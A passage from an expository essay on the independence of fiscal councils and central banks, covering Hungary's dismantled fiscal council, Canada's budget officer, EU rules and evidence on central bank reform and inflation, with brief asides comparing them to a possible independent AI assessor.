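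The council's office (Költségvetési Tanács Titkársága) had asked for 835.5 million forints for 2011, roughly €3 million, and 49 posts. The request carried the names of Kopits and the economy minister, György Matolcsy. A Fidesz MP then proposed cutting almost all of the money, and the council was left with 10 million forints, about 1 per cent of the request. After that, the government proposed disbanding the office, changing the council's membership and narrowing its work.

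According to the office's final accounts (Költségvetési Tanács Titkársága, 2011), the amendment took effect on 18 December 2010 and closed the office on 31 December. Another law ended the terms of the two members whom the central bank and the audit office had nominated. On the last day, only the chair was still on the payroll.

| | Council elected in 2009 | Replacement council |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Three, elected by Parliament for a single nine-year term | A chair chosen by the president for six years, plus the central bank governor and the head of the State Audit Office |
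| Budget | 900 million forints in 2010 | 10 million forints in 2011, with members unpaid |
| Staff | 35 on average in 2010 | None at the start |
| Main work | Forecasts, checks on fiscal rules and costings of bills | An opinion on the budget bill |

The official reason was to save money, but the government also complained about the council's judgement. The Hungarian government's *The black holes of the 2010 budget* recalled that Fidesz and a group of 29 economists had warned in 2009 that the Socialists' deficit target was unrealistic, and faulted the council for missing this. The council had judged the Socialists' forecasts more realistic than those of earlier years, but still subject to considerable risks. Even if this assessment was too generous, it was a reason to ask for better forecasts, but the government dismissed the forecasters instead.

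The heads of the British, Dutch and Swedish fiscal councils wrote a joint letter of protest, and more than 700 Hungarian academics and public figures signed a petition, but the protests had no effect. *Hungary's risky economic strategy* (2010), an analysis from the Warsaw think tank OSW, reported wide disapproval of the cut.

The rule on dismissal did not protect members because the government did not use it. Parliament could end their terms by passing a new law, without finding that any member had done anything wrong. Fidesz had two-thirds of the seats and could amend the constitution, so a constitutional guarantee would probably have failed as well. The statute did force the government to act in public and hold a vote, which a minister closing a body like AISI would not need to do.

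The governor of Hungary's central bank stayed in office during the same period. Kopits writes that the government tried to force the governor out, but the European Central Bank objected that this would break the Maastricht Treaty, which protects central banks across the EU. Hungary's Parliament could not amend the treaty by itself. Kopits concluded that probably only comparable EU standards for fiscal councils could have saved the council.

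The council was also easier to close because it was new. Kopits thinks a council needs to be tested over at least two electoral cycles, preferably under governments of different parties, before its reputation protects it. The US Congressional Budget Office, founded in 1975, earned its reputation by criticizing President Carter's administration as much as it had the previous one. Venezuela's equivalent had existed for three years when President Hugo Chávez closed it in 2000.

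Kopits also argues that investors punished Hungary. During 2010 the extra interest that Britain paid on its debt fell as the new OBR began work, while Hungary's fell before the election and then rose again. The comparison is weak evidence about councils, because Hungary was also imposing special taxes on selected industries and taking over private pension funds, either of which could have frightened investors.

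### A veto without a staff

The constitution later gave the replacement council a veto over the budget, which Kopits's council had never had. Parliament cannot adopt a budget without the council's prior consent, and the council must check whether the bill would reduce public debt relative to the size of the economy (Fiscal Council, 2025). The Orange Files, a reference site on Hungarian politics, records EU criticism of this veto in *The Budget Council*. Members chosen under one government could use it to block the next government's budget.

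In practice the council has been willing to consent to budgets despite its doubts. In its *Resolution No. 4 on the draft budget bill of 2026*, the Fiscal Council recalls describing the reserves in an earlier budget as low for the risks involved. The government did not change them, and the council approved the budget anyway. The council draws on work by other institutions, such as the State Audit Office, for its analysis. After a new chair took office in January 2024, the council's listed members included György Matolcsy, by then the central bank governor, who had been economy minister when the original office closed.

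### Canada's budget officer inside the Library

Canada's Parliament created the post of Parliamentary Budget Officer in 2006, and Kevin Page became its first holder in 2008. The law gave him little protection. The officer worked inside the Library of Parliament, which does research for MPs and senators, and depended on it for funding. The term was at most five years, and the government could end it at any time without giving a reason.

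The arrangement led to a dispute over publication almost immediately. During the 2008 election campaign, Page published an estimate of the Afghanistan war's cost to Canada. The head of the Library objected to this way of working, because the Library normally does confidential research for individual members. The office's budget for the following year was about a third smaller than planned. A parliamentary committee supported restoring the money on condition that Page accept a place within the Library. Kopits lists Canada and Sweden among the countries where a government responded to criticism by cutting a council's funding or threatening to.

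A later dispute was about the cost of F-35 fighter jets. In 2011 Page estimated that buying and running a fleet would cost about US$29 billion over thirty years, far more than the government had told the public. The next year the auditor general reported that the defence department had been using a figure of C$25 billion internally. Page had come close to that number from outside the department, but his job would have been much easier with its estimate.

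The law entitled Page to financial and economic data from departments, with some exceptions, but set out no consequences if they refused. After the government announced C$5.2 billion in annual savings in its 2012 budget, Page asked departments which jobs and services they would cut, and many declined to answer. At the request of Thomas Mulcair, the leader of the opposition, Page asked the Federal Court to rule on whether such questions fell within the officer's mandate.

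The court dismissed the case in April 2013, a month after Page's term had ended. It found the question hypothetical, because Page had not yet asked for the data on Mulcair's behalf and been refused. But the judge rejected the argument that only Parliament could deal with such disputes, and held that Parliament had meant the officer to shield individual members from the will of the majority. The ruling therefore allowed for a future case, but it came too late for Page to get the figures.

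### The 2017 law and the vacancy of 2026

In 2017 Parliament took the office out of the Library and made its head an agent of Parliament, separate from the government. Both Houses must approve an appointment. The officer serves for up to seven years, and the government can remove the officer early only for cause and at the request of both Houses. The officer's right of access now also covers many state-owned companies. The officer can report a refusal to the Speakers or to a committee, but the law still relies on Parliament to put pressure on a department that will not comply. Political parties can also ask the officer to cost their election promises, which the OBR's act does not allow the OBR to do.

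The new law did not guarantee that someone would hold the post. Yves Giroux's seven-year term ended in September 2025, and the government had not found a successor. C.D. Howe Institute's *A New Parliamentary Budget Officer and a Chance for Renewal* points out that everyone had known the date since Giroux's appointment. Jason Jacques, an official in the office, took over as interim officer, but the law limits interim appointments to six months. The Canadian Press (2026) reported that his term ran out on 2 March without a replacement, leaving the office unable to publish new reports or accept requests from parliamentarians.

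On 9 March the government nominated Annette Ryan, a deputy director of Canada's financial intelligence agency. In *Annette Ryan, Canada's Next PBO, Will Rise to the Challenge* (2026), Page called Ryan an excellent choice. Part of the hearing before MPs was about why Jacques had not got the job, according to Narcity's *MPs approve Annette Ryan as next PBO* (2026), and the Commons approved Ryan by 164 votes to 153, with the Conservatives and the Bloc Québécois against. Ryan took office on 22 April. The Office of the Parliamentary Budget Officer said in *Annette Ryan appointed Parliamentary Budget Officer* (2026) that it had "now fully resumed its activities".

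Seven weeks is a long time for a fiscal council to publish nothing when its reports matter most while Parliament is debating. As with the vacancy for OBR chair, nobody has shown that the government delayed on purpose. The OBR still had two committee members to carry on its work that spring, whereas Canada's act gives its powers to a single officer.

How strongly a legislature supports an assessor at appointment is a poor guide to how it will treat the assessor once the findings become awkward. Hungary's Parliament elected its council unanimously and dismantled it the following year. Ryan starts with many MPs opposed, but the narrow vote is therefore only weak evidence of future trouble.

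### Counting councils

*Fiscal Council Dataset*, the IMF's survey (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025), counted 54 councils at the end of 2024, more than three times as many as at the time of the financial crisis. Their staffs range from 3 people to more than 200. To qualify, a body must be permanent, assess fiscal policy publicly and independently of party politics, match the main OECD principles and be visibly active, for example by keeping a website up to date. Its mandate can come from a statute or from the executive.

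The survey covers most of the protections discussed here. It records, largely as yes-or-no answers, whether a council has legal independence, safeguards for its funding and access to information guaranteed by legislation, and how it communicates with the public. It also records the size of each council's staff and who appoints and dismisses its leaders. But Alonso and colleagues state that they code legal arrangements, not how far governments respect them.

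Hungary is among the 54. Kopits left its replacement council out of a similar list in 2011 because the council had a part-time, unpaid chair and no technical staff. The number of councils is therefore a poor guide to how many can tell a finance minister something unwelcome. Counting legal safeguards can also mislead, since Hungary's first council would have scored well on them in the summer of 2010.

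Austria, which has two such bodies, has a milder form of the gap. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports that Austria's Fiscal Advisory Council has a legal right of access but sometimes struggles to get internal information, so it collects it through informal contacts. The Austrian Institute of Economic Research, a non-profit association that makes the official economic forecast, has only a memorandum of understanding but reports full access in practice. One likely reason is that the government needs the institute's forecast to write its budget, so withholding data would hurt the government too.

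### Whether councils reduce optimism

The case for fiscal councils starts from errors in official forecasts. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (2011), by the Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel, compares official forecasts in 33 countries with what later happened. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, and the error was larger the further ahead they were made.

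| Forecast horizon | Budget balance too optimistic by | Economic growth too optimistic by |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 percentage points |
| Two years | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 percentage points |
| Three years | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 percentage points |

The pattern fits optimism bias. A forecast for next year will soon be tested, but one for three years ahead may not be tested until after an election. Governments were also more optimistic during booms, when they were least willing to save despite having the most reason to. Some of the average error was bad luck, because the data extend into the financial crisis, which almost nobody forecast.

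Frankel found larger forecast biases among euro countries, which had promised to keep their deficits under 3 per cent of GDP. A finance minister who must meet a limit can cut spending or predict more growth, and predicting more growth is easier. Fiscal rules may therefore increase the temptation to distort forecasts, unless someone other than the minister makes the forecasts.

Frankel cited Chile as a country that had solved this problem. From 2000 its governments aimed for a budget that would show a small surplus, at first 1 per cent of GDP, when the economy was at its usual strength and copper, the main export, was at its long-run price. Two panels of outside experts made these estimates instead of the finance ministry. One estimated the economy's trend and the other the copper price over the coming ten years, and the ministry put their answers into its formula. During the copper boom of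 the mid-2000s the panels treated much of the extra revenue as temporary. Chile ran surpluses and could afford to spend more when the recession came in 2008–09.

Chile's official forecasts showed no optimistic bias in Frankel's data. The design is appealing because it is modest. Politicians kept control of the target and gave up only the two numbers they had most reason to distort. But the evidence comes from one country, whose governments in those years were unusually willing to leave money unspent when voters demanded it. Kopits reports that by 2011 Chile was considering a formal council in addition to the panels.

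In *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility* (2014), Debrun and Kinda, who built the IMF's first dataset of fiscal councils, found better budgets and forecasts where councils were operationally independent, made or publicly assessed budget forecasts, monitored fiscal rules and had a strong presence in public debate. Having a council was not enough by itself. In *Independent Fiscal Councils* (2018), Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues compared the plans that EU governments submit to Brussels with the results. Forecasts were more accurate and less optimistic where a council existed, and governments with councils kept to their fiscal rules more often.

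None of these studies could assign councils to countries at random. A government that wants honest forecasts is more likely to create a council, and would probably have made better forecasts than other governments even without one. Kopits raises this objection and also argues that studies can understate a council's effect. A government may drop a dishonest plan because it knows the council would expose it, which leaves no public dispute for a researcher to count. Kopits also criticises an earlier study by Debrun and Kumar (2007) for using an index that grouped very different institutions together.

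Evidence from Europe partly avoids this problem because many governments there were required to set up councils, and a council imposed from outside is less likely to reflect a government's own preference for fiscal discipline. A 2013 EU regulation required euro countries to have councils, and Fasone notes in *The Constitutional Role of Independent Fiscal Institutions in the Eurozone* that Ireland and Greece set theirs up as a condition of financial help. However, the EU also began supervising budgets more closely in those years and economies recovered, both of which would also have made forecasts look less optimistic. Kopits gives a similar reason for caution about Hungary, where budgets became more realistic while the IMF and the European Commission were monitoring the country.

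Councils probably reduce optimism in official forecasts where they work on the forecast itself and people hear what they say, but it is unclear how much of the improvement they cause. Not all official forecasts need correcting. Austria's Fiscal Advisory Council examined the institute's and the finance ministry's forecasts from 2005 to 2023 and found no systematic bias in either set.

### Comply or explain

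A fiscal council cannot overrule a minister, so some countries have a "comply or explain" rule, which requires the government to follow the council's view or publicly justify departing from it. If the council says that a growth forecast of 3 per cent is too high, the finance minister can keep the number but has to say why. Elected politicians still make the decision, but journalists and opposition MPs get a written answer they can check against later events.

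A duty to explain works only if the explanation arrives while people still care. The Austrian government has promised to answer its Fiscal Advisory Council, and the Commission judges its replies regular and meaningful. But in 2024, according to the council, the official reaction took more than two months and attracted no real media attention. Respected published figures can constrain a government even without a duty to explain. Belgium's government has no duty to respond to its Federal Planning Bureau, but it must use the bureau's economic forecasts. It may make its own budget forecasts, though in practice these stay close to the bureau's published ones.

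EU Directive 2024/1265 turned much of this into law. It requires member states to:

- establish their councils through laws, regulations or binding administrative rules;
- choose members for their expertise, through transparent procedures;
- ensure that councils take no instructions and can communicate publicly in good time;
- provide adequate and stable resources and timely access to information;
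- have independent evaluators review the councils regularly;
- follow the councils' assessments or explain publicly, within two months, why not.

Earlier EU law was much weaker for countries outside the euro, such as Hungary. A 2011 directive required only independent analysis of whether governments were keeping their fiscal rules, and a more detailed 2013 regulation applied only to euro countries. The new directive comes close to the minimum standards Kopits wanted.

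Member states had until 31 December 2025 to bring their laws into line. Two months before that date, some had not adopted all the changes they planned. At that point the Commission counted 31 fiscal bodies in 26 countries, with Poland the only member state without one. The Commission must report on these bodies' capacity every five years and consider whether to propose further minimum standards.

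Had the directive been in force in 2010, Hungary's first council could have argued that a 99 per cent budget cut violated the requirement for stable resources, and the Commission could have taken Hungary to the EU's court. Such cases usually take years, and Fidesz emptied the council's office less than two months after its critical opinion, so a judgment would have come too late to keep the council working. The threat of a case might still have made the government hesitate, as the treaty did over the central bank governor.

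## The Bank of England and the evidence on central bank independence

A fiscal council guards against a government that misjudges or misstates its finances. The usual case for an independent central bank is instead that even an honest and well-informed government will struggle to keep a promise of low inflation. Economists made that argument in the 1970s and 1980s, Britain acted on it in 1997, and researchers have since tested it against inflation in dozens of countries.

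### Why a promise of low inflation is hard to keep

Suppose a government promises low inflation, and workers and firms believe it and agree next year's wages accordingly. The government then has a reason to break its promise. If it cuts interest rates, prices rise faster than wages, labour becomes cheaper for firms, and they hire more people. But workers can anticipate this and ask for higher wages from the start, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

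A short model makes the argument exact. The government wants to make this loss as small as possible:

½π² + ½λ(y − y* − k)²

Here π is inflation, measured from its ideal rate, y is output and y* is the normal level of output. The government would like output to be k above normal, and λ is the weight it puts on output compared with inflation. Output rises above normal only when inflation takes people by surprise:

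y = y* + a(π − πᵉ)

The term πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages, and a measures how strongly a surprise raises output. Once wages are set, πᵉ is fixed and the government chooses π. A little more inflation adds to the first part of the loss and reduces the second. The two effects balance where

π = λa[k − a(π − πᵉ)]

The public can also foresee the government's choice. If it does, π equals πᵉ, so there is no surprise inflation and output stays at y*. The equation then reduces to π = λak, which economists call the inflation bias.

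The table gives the results for λ = 0.5, a = 1 and k = 4, with inflation and output in percentage points. The last column always uses the government's own λ.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output above normal | Government's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People believe the promise and the government keeps it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| People believe the promise and the government breaks it | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
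| People foresee what the government will do | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6.00 |
| People foresee what a banker with λ = 0.1 will do | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 4.08 |

The government gets its best result when people believe its promise and it then breaks it. People know this, so they do not believe the promise, and the government ends up with its worst result. It would do better if it could commit itself to keeping the promise.

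In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this kind of trap, where the best plan stops being the best once other people have acted on it, and called it time inconsistency. Robert Barro and David Gordon developed the inflation case in 1983. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed avoiding the trap by handing the decision to a "conservative" central banker who cares less about output than the government does. In the example, a banker with λ = 0.1 lowers inflation from 2 to 0.4 without reducing output.

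Rogoff's solution has a drawback when an unexpected shock hits the economy after people have agreed their wages. Suppose a shock would cut output by 3 per cent if inflation did not change. The government in the example would let inflation rise by 1 percentage point, limiting the fall in output to 2 per cent. The conservative banker would allow only 0.27 points of extra inflation, and output would fall by 2.7 per cent. With these numbers, the banker is still the better choice unless shocks are very large, with a standard deviation above 6.6 per cent of output. With a smaller inflation bias, the government could be the better choice. Rogoff therefore recommended someone who dislikes inflation more than the government does but still cares about output.

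The remedy also fails if people expect the government to take the decision back. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) quotes a children's story in which Frog tries to stop himself and Toad from eating cookies. Frog puts the cookies in a box, ties it with string and places it on a high shelf, and at each step Toad points out that they can undo it. A legislature can likewise repeal a statute it passed on central bank independence, though only in public.

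The model probably does not explain the worst inflations. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues argue in *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (2008) that most governments with very high inflation printed money because they could not fund their spending through taxes and borrowing, not because they wanted to raise employment through surprise inflation. Britain in the 1990s was closer to the model, with moderate inflation and a chancellor who set interest rates and also had to win elections.

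### What Britain delegated

Gordon Brown announced on 6 May 1997, five days after Labour won the general election, that the Bank of England would set interest rates. The new rate-setting committee began meeting that June, a year before the *Bank of England Act 1998* took effect. Like the OBR in 2010, it started work on a chancellor's authority rather than under statute.

The Act tells the Bank to maintain price stability and, "subject to that", to support the government's economic policy, but the Treasury defines price stability. The Bank thus has instrument independence without goal independence. The Treasury must restate the definition at least once a year, publish it and lay it before Parliament. The target was 2.5 per cent on one measure of inflation until Brown changed it in December 2003 to 2 per cent on another. A chancellor who wanted higher inflation could raise the target by written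 notice, without a vote, though investors would see the notice and immediately demand higher interest rates.

Nine people set the interest rate: the governor, three deputy governors, the Bank's chief economist and four outsiders, whom the chancellor chooses for their knowledge or experience. In 1998 the Bank's own members were the governor, two deputy governors and two other officials. The governor serves a single eight-year term, the deputies serve five years and the outsiders three. The Bank can remove an outsider early only with the chancellor's consent and on grounds such as long absence or unfitness. According to the Bank of England's *The BoE Act*, a Treasury representative may attend meetings and speak but not vote.

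These protections are weaker than the OBR's in one respect. The House of Commons Treasury Committee can refuse a chancellor's choice for the OBR, but it can only question the people chosen to set interest rates. Because the outsiders' terms are short, a chancellor who stays in office for a full parliament will fill all four of their seats at least once.

The Bank's protection is stronger in two other respects. Section 17 of the Act lets it require banks and certain other financial firms to provide information about their finances that it considers necessary for monetary policy. The OBR's right of access covers only government departments, so the Bank's power is the closer precedent for a body that needs information from private companies. However, the Treasury controls the scope of this power. After consulting the Bank and others, it can specify by order which financial affairs are relevant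 and which kinds of firm must comply.

The Bank also does not depend on the Treasury for an annual budget. The Bank of England's *BoE Charter* records that the 1998 Act put its funding on a statutory basis. For many years banks had to hold interest-free deposits at the Bank, which funded itself partly by investing them. A levy on banks replaced this arrangement in 2024. The industry therefore pays, as in the fee-funded model Quintyn and Taylor discussed for bank supervisors, but the law sets the terms.

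The Bank must announce each interest-rate decision as soon as practicable and publish minutes that record how every member voted, so the public can see who voted for a politically convenient cut. The Act originally allowed six weeks for the minutes, but since 2015 the Bank has released them with the decision. The Bank must also publish regular reports on inflation and on how it expects to meet its objectives, and only the committee can approve them.

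If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must write an open letter to the chancellor explaining why, what the committee is doing about it and how long the problem will last. This duty comes from the Treasury's remit and does not appear in the Act.

### The power to override

Section 19 of the Act lets the Treasury give the Bank directions on monetary policy by order if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. The Treasury must first consult the governor and then lay the order before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, and after three months in any case. While it is in force, the Bank's duty to maintain price stability is suspended.

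The 28 days do not include time when Parliament is dissolved or on a long break. An order made at the start of a summer recess or an election campaign could therefore run for most of its three months before Parliament voted on it. The Treasury also decides whether circumstances are extreme.

No government has used the power to override the Bank, which was still in the *Bank of England Act 1998* in May 2025. Publicity is probably the main deterrent. A chancellor who used the power would have to sign an order, defend it in Parliament and face investors' reaction, whereas before 1997 a chancellor could decline the governor's advice in a private meeting. The override also protects the Bank indirectly, because ministers who can lawfully step in during a crisis have less reason to repeal the whole Act.

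### Britain's inflation since 1997

The announcement of May 1997 is an unusually clean test of whether people believe delegation will lower inflation, because it surprised markets. The gap between the yields on ordinary British government bonds and those on inflation-linked ones is a rough measure of the inflation investors expect. For long-dated bonds, that gap fell by about half a percentage point before Parliament had passed any legislation. Part of the gap compensates investors for the risk of inflation, so expected inflation itself may have fallen by less. But a fall in either expected inflation or the compensation for risk is what Rogoff's argument predicts.

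For the next ten years inflation stayed so close to the target that no governor had to write a letter until April 2007. The Bank cannot take all the credit, because the government had been aiming at an inflation target since 1992 and, as Acemoglu and colleagues point out, British inflation was already low before the reform. Inflation was also low in most rich countries in those years.

Inflation was much less stable in later years. It passed 5 per cent in 2008 and again in 2011. After the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, it reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, the highest for about forty years. The committee began raising its interest rate from 0.1 per cent in December 2021, which many critics considered too late, and stopped at 5.25 per cent in August 2023. Inflation was back at 2 per cent in May 2024 but rose again to 3.8 per cent in the summer of 2025.

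Independence did not prevent high inflation, but it is harder to say whether a chancellor would have done worse. Inflation also rose to about 9 per cent in the United States and above 10 per cent in the euro area, both of which had independent central banks, so shared causes such as energy prices and disrupted trade clearly mattered. In 1975, when chancellors controlled interest rates and oil had also become much more expensive, British inflation exceeded 20 per cent. That comparison is only suggestive, because the two periods differ in many other ways, including the power of trade unions.

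The independent committee did keep raising interest rates while mortgage costs climbed and a general election approached, which, according to the theory, politicians find difficult. Because the Bank had a numerical target, everyone could also see how badly it had missed. An AI assessor may have no comparable number to be judged by.

### Turning laws into scores

Economists cannot separate the effect of a law from everything else that happened in a single country, so they compared many countries. In the most influential early work, Cukierman and colleagues read the central bank laws of up to 72 countries, 21 industrial and 51 developing, from 1950 to 1989. They scored each law on 16 variables, from 0 (least independent) to 1 (most independent), and combined the scores using weights they chose by judgement.

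| Group of variables | Number | Weight | A law scores high if | A law scores low if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | 4 | 0.20 | The term exceeds eight years and the law has no provision for dismissal | The term is under four years and the executive can dismiss at will |
| Policy formulation | 3 | 0.15 | The bank alone sets monetary policy and has the final word in a conflict | The bank has no say and the executive always prevails |
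| Objectives | 1 | 0.15 | Price stability is the main or only goal and the bank can insist on it | The stated goals leave out price stability |
| Lending to the government | 8 | 0.50 | The bank may not lend to the government | The law sets no limit on lending |

For-cause removal scores 0.83 on its variable. A five-year term scores 0.5.

In the 1980s West Germany scored highest for central bank independence, at 0.69, ahead of Switzerland and Austria, and all three had inflation of 3 or 4 per cent. Britain scored 0.27 and had inflation of 7 per cent. Among industrial countries, higher scores went with lower inflation. The estimated relationship implies that replacing Belgium's law, which scored 0.17, with West Germany's would lower inflation by about three percentage points a year.

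The result depended almost entirely on the rules about lending to the government. When Cukierman and colleagues used only those rules, the rules explained inflation about as well as the whole index did. The rules on governors, policy-making and objectives added nothing significant. *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, a Congressional Research Service review for the US Congress, describes a similar pattern and says that the researchers tended to neglect it.

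This finding matters for anyone using central banks as a model, because a fixed term and for-cause removal are the easiest protections to copy for an AI assessor, while a ban on lending to the government has no obvious counterpart. Governors in industrial countries kept their jobs for at least five years on average whatever the law allowed, so the data contained few cases in which a tenure rule could have made a difference. The finding therefore does not show that such rules are useless.

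### Why the turnover of governors predicted inflation

In developing countries, scores for legal central bank independence were unrelated to inflation. The typical score was almost the same as in industrial countries, so the law could not explain the difference in inflation between the two groups. Peru and Nicaragua scored above most other countries but had some of the world's highest inflation.

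Cukierman and colleagues therefore counted how often each country changed its governor. Argentina's law set a four-year term for the governor, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government or the finance minister changed. Between 1950 and 1989, Argentine governors lasted about 13 months on average. More than half of the developing countries changed governors more often than any industrial country did. The length of the legal term and the decade together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in turnover.

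The link between turnover and inflation in these countries was strong. The study's estimate implies that if a country with a new governor every ten years had 10 per cent inflation, a similar country with a new governor every two years would have about 25 per cent. The likely reason is that frequent changes give politicians repeated chances to pick someone compliant. A governor who expects to leave before the next election also has little reason to start an unpopular policy that will take years to work. Cukierman and colleagues thought the danger began at about one change every four or five years, when governors start to change more often than governments.

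Turnover is still only a rough measure of practical independence. A governor who always obeys the government may keep the job for decades. Iceland had the fewest changes of governor among the industrial countries and the highest inflation. Governors can also lose their jobs because of high inflation, which would make turnover a result of inflation as well as a cause.

Cukierman and colleagues tested for this by looking at the order of events. High turnover in one decade predicted higher inflation in the next, even after allowing for how high inflation already was. High inflation also predicted higher turnover in the following decade. They concluded that a country can fall into a vicious circle, in which inflation discredits the central bank and leaves it less able to resist demands for more money.

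### Whether independence causes low inflation

Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, made the case for delegation look even stronger, because independence seemed to have no economic downside. Among 16 rich countries, those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, a relationship they described as a "near perfect negative correlation". They found little evidence that independence affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates, or how much these varied.

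The second finding fits poorly with Rogoff's theory, in which a conservative central banker lets output vary more after a shock. The effect may have been too small to detect in 16 countries. Perhaps people trusted the independent banks to reverse any rise in inflation, so those banks could respond to shocks as much as other banks did. Or perhaps something other than the law kept inflation low.

The economist Adam Posen argued for the last of these explanations in the 1990s. He thought countries differ in how much opposition to inflation there is, especially from banks and other financial firms. Where opposition is strong, politicians set up an independent central bank and support it when it raises interest rates. A law making the central bank independent achieves little where opposition is weak, because nobody defends the bank. Opposition to inflation would then produce both the law and low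 inflation, so the two would go together even if the law did nothing.

West Germany fits Posen's account well. It had the most protective law in the sample and a public that remembered the hyperinflation of 1923. Japan fits it too. Its central bank scored only 0.18 and took orders from the finance ministry, yet inflation averaged 3 per cent in the 1980s. Cukierman and colleagues attributed this to the ministry's unusually strong dislike of inflation.

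Comparing each country with itself before and after a reform partly solves this problem. It removes the effect of lasting differences in national attitudes, but not of changes in attitude. After years of rising prices, voters may turn against inflation and elect a government that both cuts spending and makes the central bank independent. Romelli's earlier study, *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design*, found that reforms tend to follow episodes of high inflation. Since very high inflation usually comes down eventually, any reform passed near its peak will look effective.

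### Where reforms worked

Acemoglu and colleagues used such before-and-after comparisons for 52 countries from 1972 to 2005. They expected reform to help most where politicians face some constraints, but not many. Inflation is unlikely to be very high to begin with if courts, legislatures and voters already restrain politicians, and politicians whom nothing restrains can ignore the new law.

Zimbabwe shows the second problem. A 1995 law gave its central bank control of its own budget and made low inflation its only objective. When President Robert Mugabe's government later ran out of other ways to reward the army and its main supporters, it turned to printing money, and hyperinflation followed.

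To test the idea more widely, Acemoglu and colleagues sorted countries by a standard seven-point score for the limits on a head of government's power. Across all 52 countries, the fall in inflation after a reform was too small to distinguish from chance. Among countries that reformed, those with middling constraints saw a clear drop of about 24 percentage points at the sample's average inflation rate, or 11 points at its much lower median. Countries with strong constraints, including most rich democracies, showed no effect. Countries with weak constraints mostly showed none either, but their results varied and in several tests did not differ reliably from the middle group's.

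Acemoglu and colleagues avoided calling these results causal. Governments often made their central banks independent as part of a larger programme against inflation. Argentina, for example, tied its currency to the dollar shortly before its central bank reform. In some countries inflation had begun to fall before the reform, although checking for these earlier falls did not remove the result for the middle group.

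Where reform did reduce inflation, politicians sometimes found another way to reward their supporters. Acemoglu and colleagues call this a seesaw effect. After Colombia made its central bank independent in 1991, inflation fell but government spending rose as a share of the economy. President Ernesto Samper, who faced impeachment over drug money in his 1994 campaign, could not order the central bank to provide cheap credit as governments had done in the 1970s. Commentators at the time believed Samper bought support with large pay rises for public employees, particularly teachers. Across the sample, spending tended to rise after reform in the countries with middling constraints, though this evidence is weaker than the evidence on inflation.

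Reform may still be worthwhile in well-governed countries, even though the data show no effect there. As Acemoglu and colleagues note, the benefit may be too small to detect when inflation is already low, or it may be insurance against a future government that behaves worse. Averages over ordinary years are poor evidence about the value of such insurance. No British government has used the override since 1998, but that does not show how much the Act would restrain a chancellor who badly wanted to use the override.

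More recent evidence on reform in democracies is more favourable. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque (2025), in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?*, found that reforms had the greatest impact in democracies, where central banks must answer publicly for their decisions. The impact was also notable in countries with high public debt, where governments are most tempted to have the central bank finance them. These findings do not directly contradict the earlier study, because Jung and colleagues measured excess growth of the money supply rather than inflation. Both studies imply that a law works better when someone outside the government can enforce it, and Hungary's fiscal council lacked such help in 2010.

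Timing may explain part of the disagreement among earlier studies. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, found that greater independence lowers inflation much more in the long run than in the short run. A European Central Bank study, summarised in Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026), measured credibility by how close inflation came to official targets. It found that a reform of average size for the years 1990 to 2020 raised credibility by a modest 6 per cent after ten years. The ECB, which has an obvious interest in the result, called the relationship causal, but its method mainly traces what happens after a reform and cannot rule out that a change in public opinion caused both the reform and the gain in credibility.

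Taken together, these studies indicate that independence probably helps to lower inflation, most clearly where inflation has been a serious problem and the government cannot simply disregard the law. The strong correlations of the early 1990s overstated the effect, because public opinion and other policies had caused some of the lower inflation attributed to the law.

### A century of reforms

Researchers have disagreed about how to score central bank independence. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Mangano's 1998 comparison of two leading indexes, Cukierman's and one by three Italian economists. The indexes shared nine criteria and 17 countries, but about a third of the shared scores raised real problems of interpretation. The two teams read the law differently for nearly 60 per cent of countries on whether the central bank could buy debt directly from its government. Eijffinger and de Haan report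 in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* that newer indexes derived from Cukierman's still give strikingly different scores to some central banks.

*Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli, 2024) presents the most detailed index now available. The index covers 155 countries between 1923 and 2023 and uses 42 criteria in six equally weighted groups. Four of the groups resemble Cukierman's. The other two cover financial independence, such as who approves the bank's budget and who must restore its capital after losses, and the duty to publish reports and audited accounts. Lending rules count for far less than in Cukierman's 1992 index, but equal weighting is also a judgment call.

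Romelli counted 370 reforms that changed a central bank's independence score, of which 279 raised it and 91 lowered it. The average score rose from 0.44 in the 1950s to 0.67 in 2018–2023. Central banks in low-income countries now score almost as high as those in rich ones, largely because one 2010 reform raised the score of the central bank shared by several West African states from 0.36 to 0.81. Governments' habits rarely change as quickly as the law did in that case.

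About a quarter of the reforms reduced the central bank's independence. Since 2016, 35 reforms have increased independence and only 7 have reduced it, according to a summary of Romelli's figures by IMFS (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt. But the institute also reported that *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga, 2025) found large differences within and between regions, and numerous reforms in the past two decades that reduced independence. Garriga's separate dataset covers 192 countries from 1970 to 2023.

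Politics explains some of these reversals. *Populism and central bank independence*, an article from the European financial research network SUERF, reports that when populism rises in a country, its central bank's legal independence tends to fall. The analysis controls for other influences, such as government debt and checks and balances.

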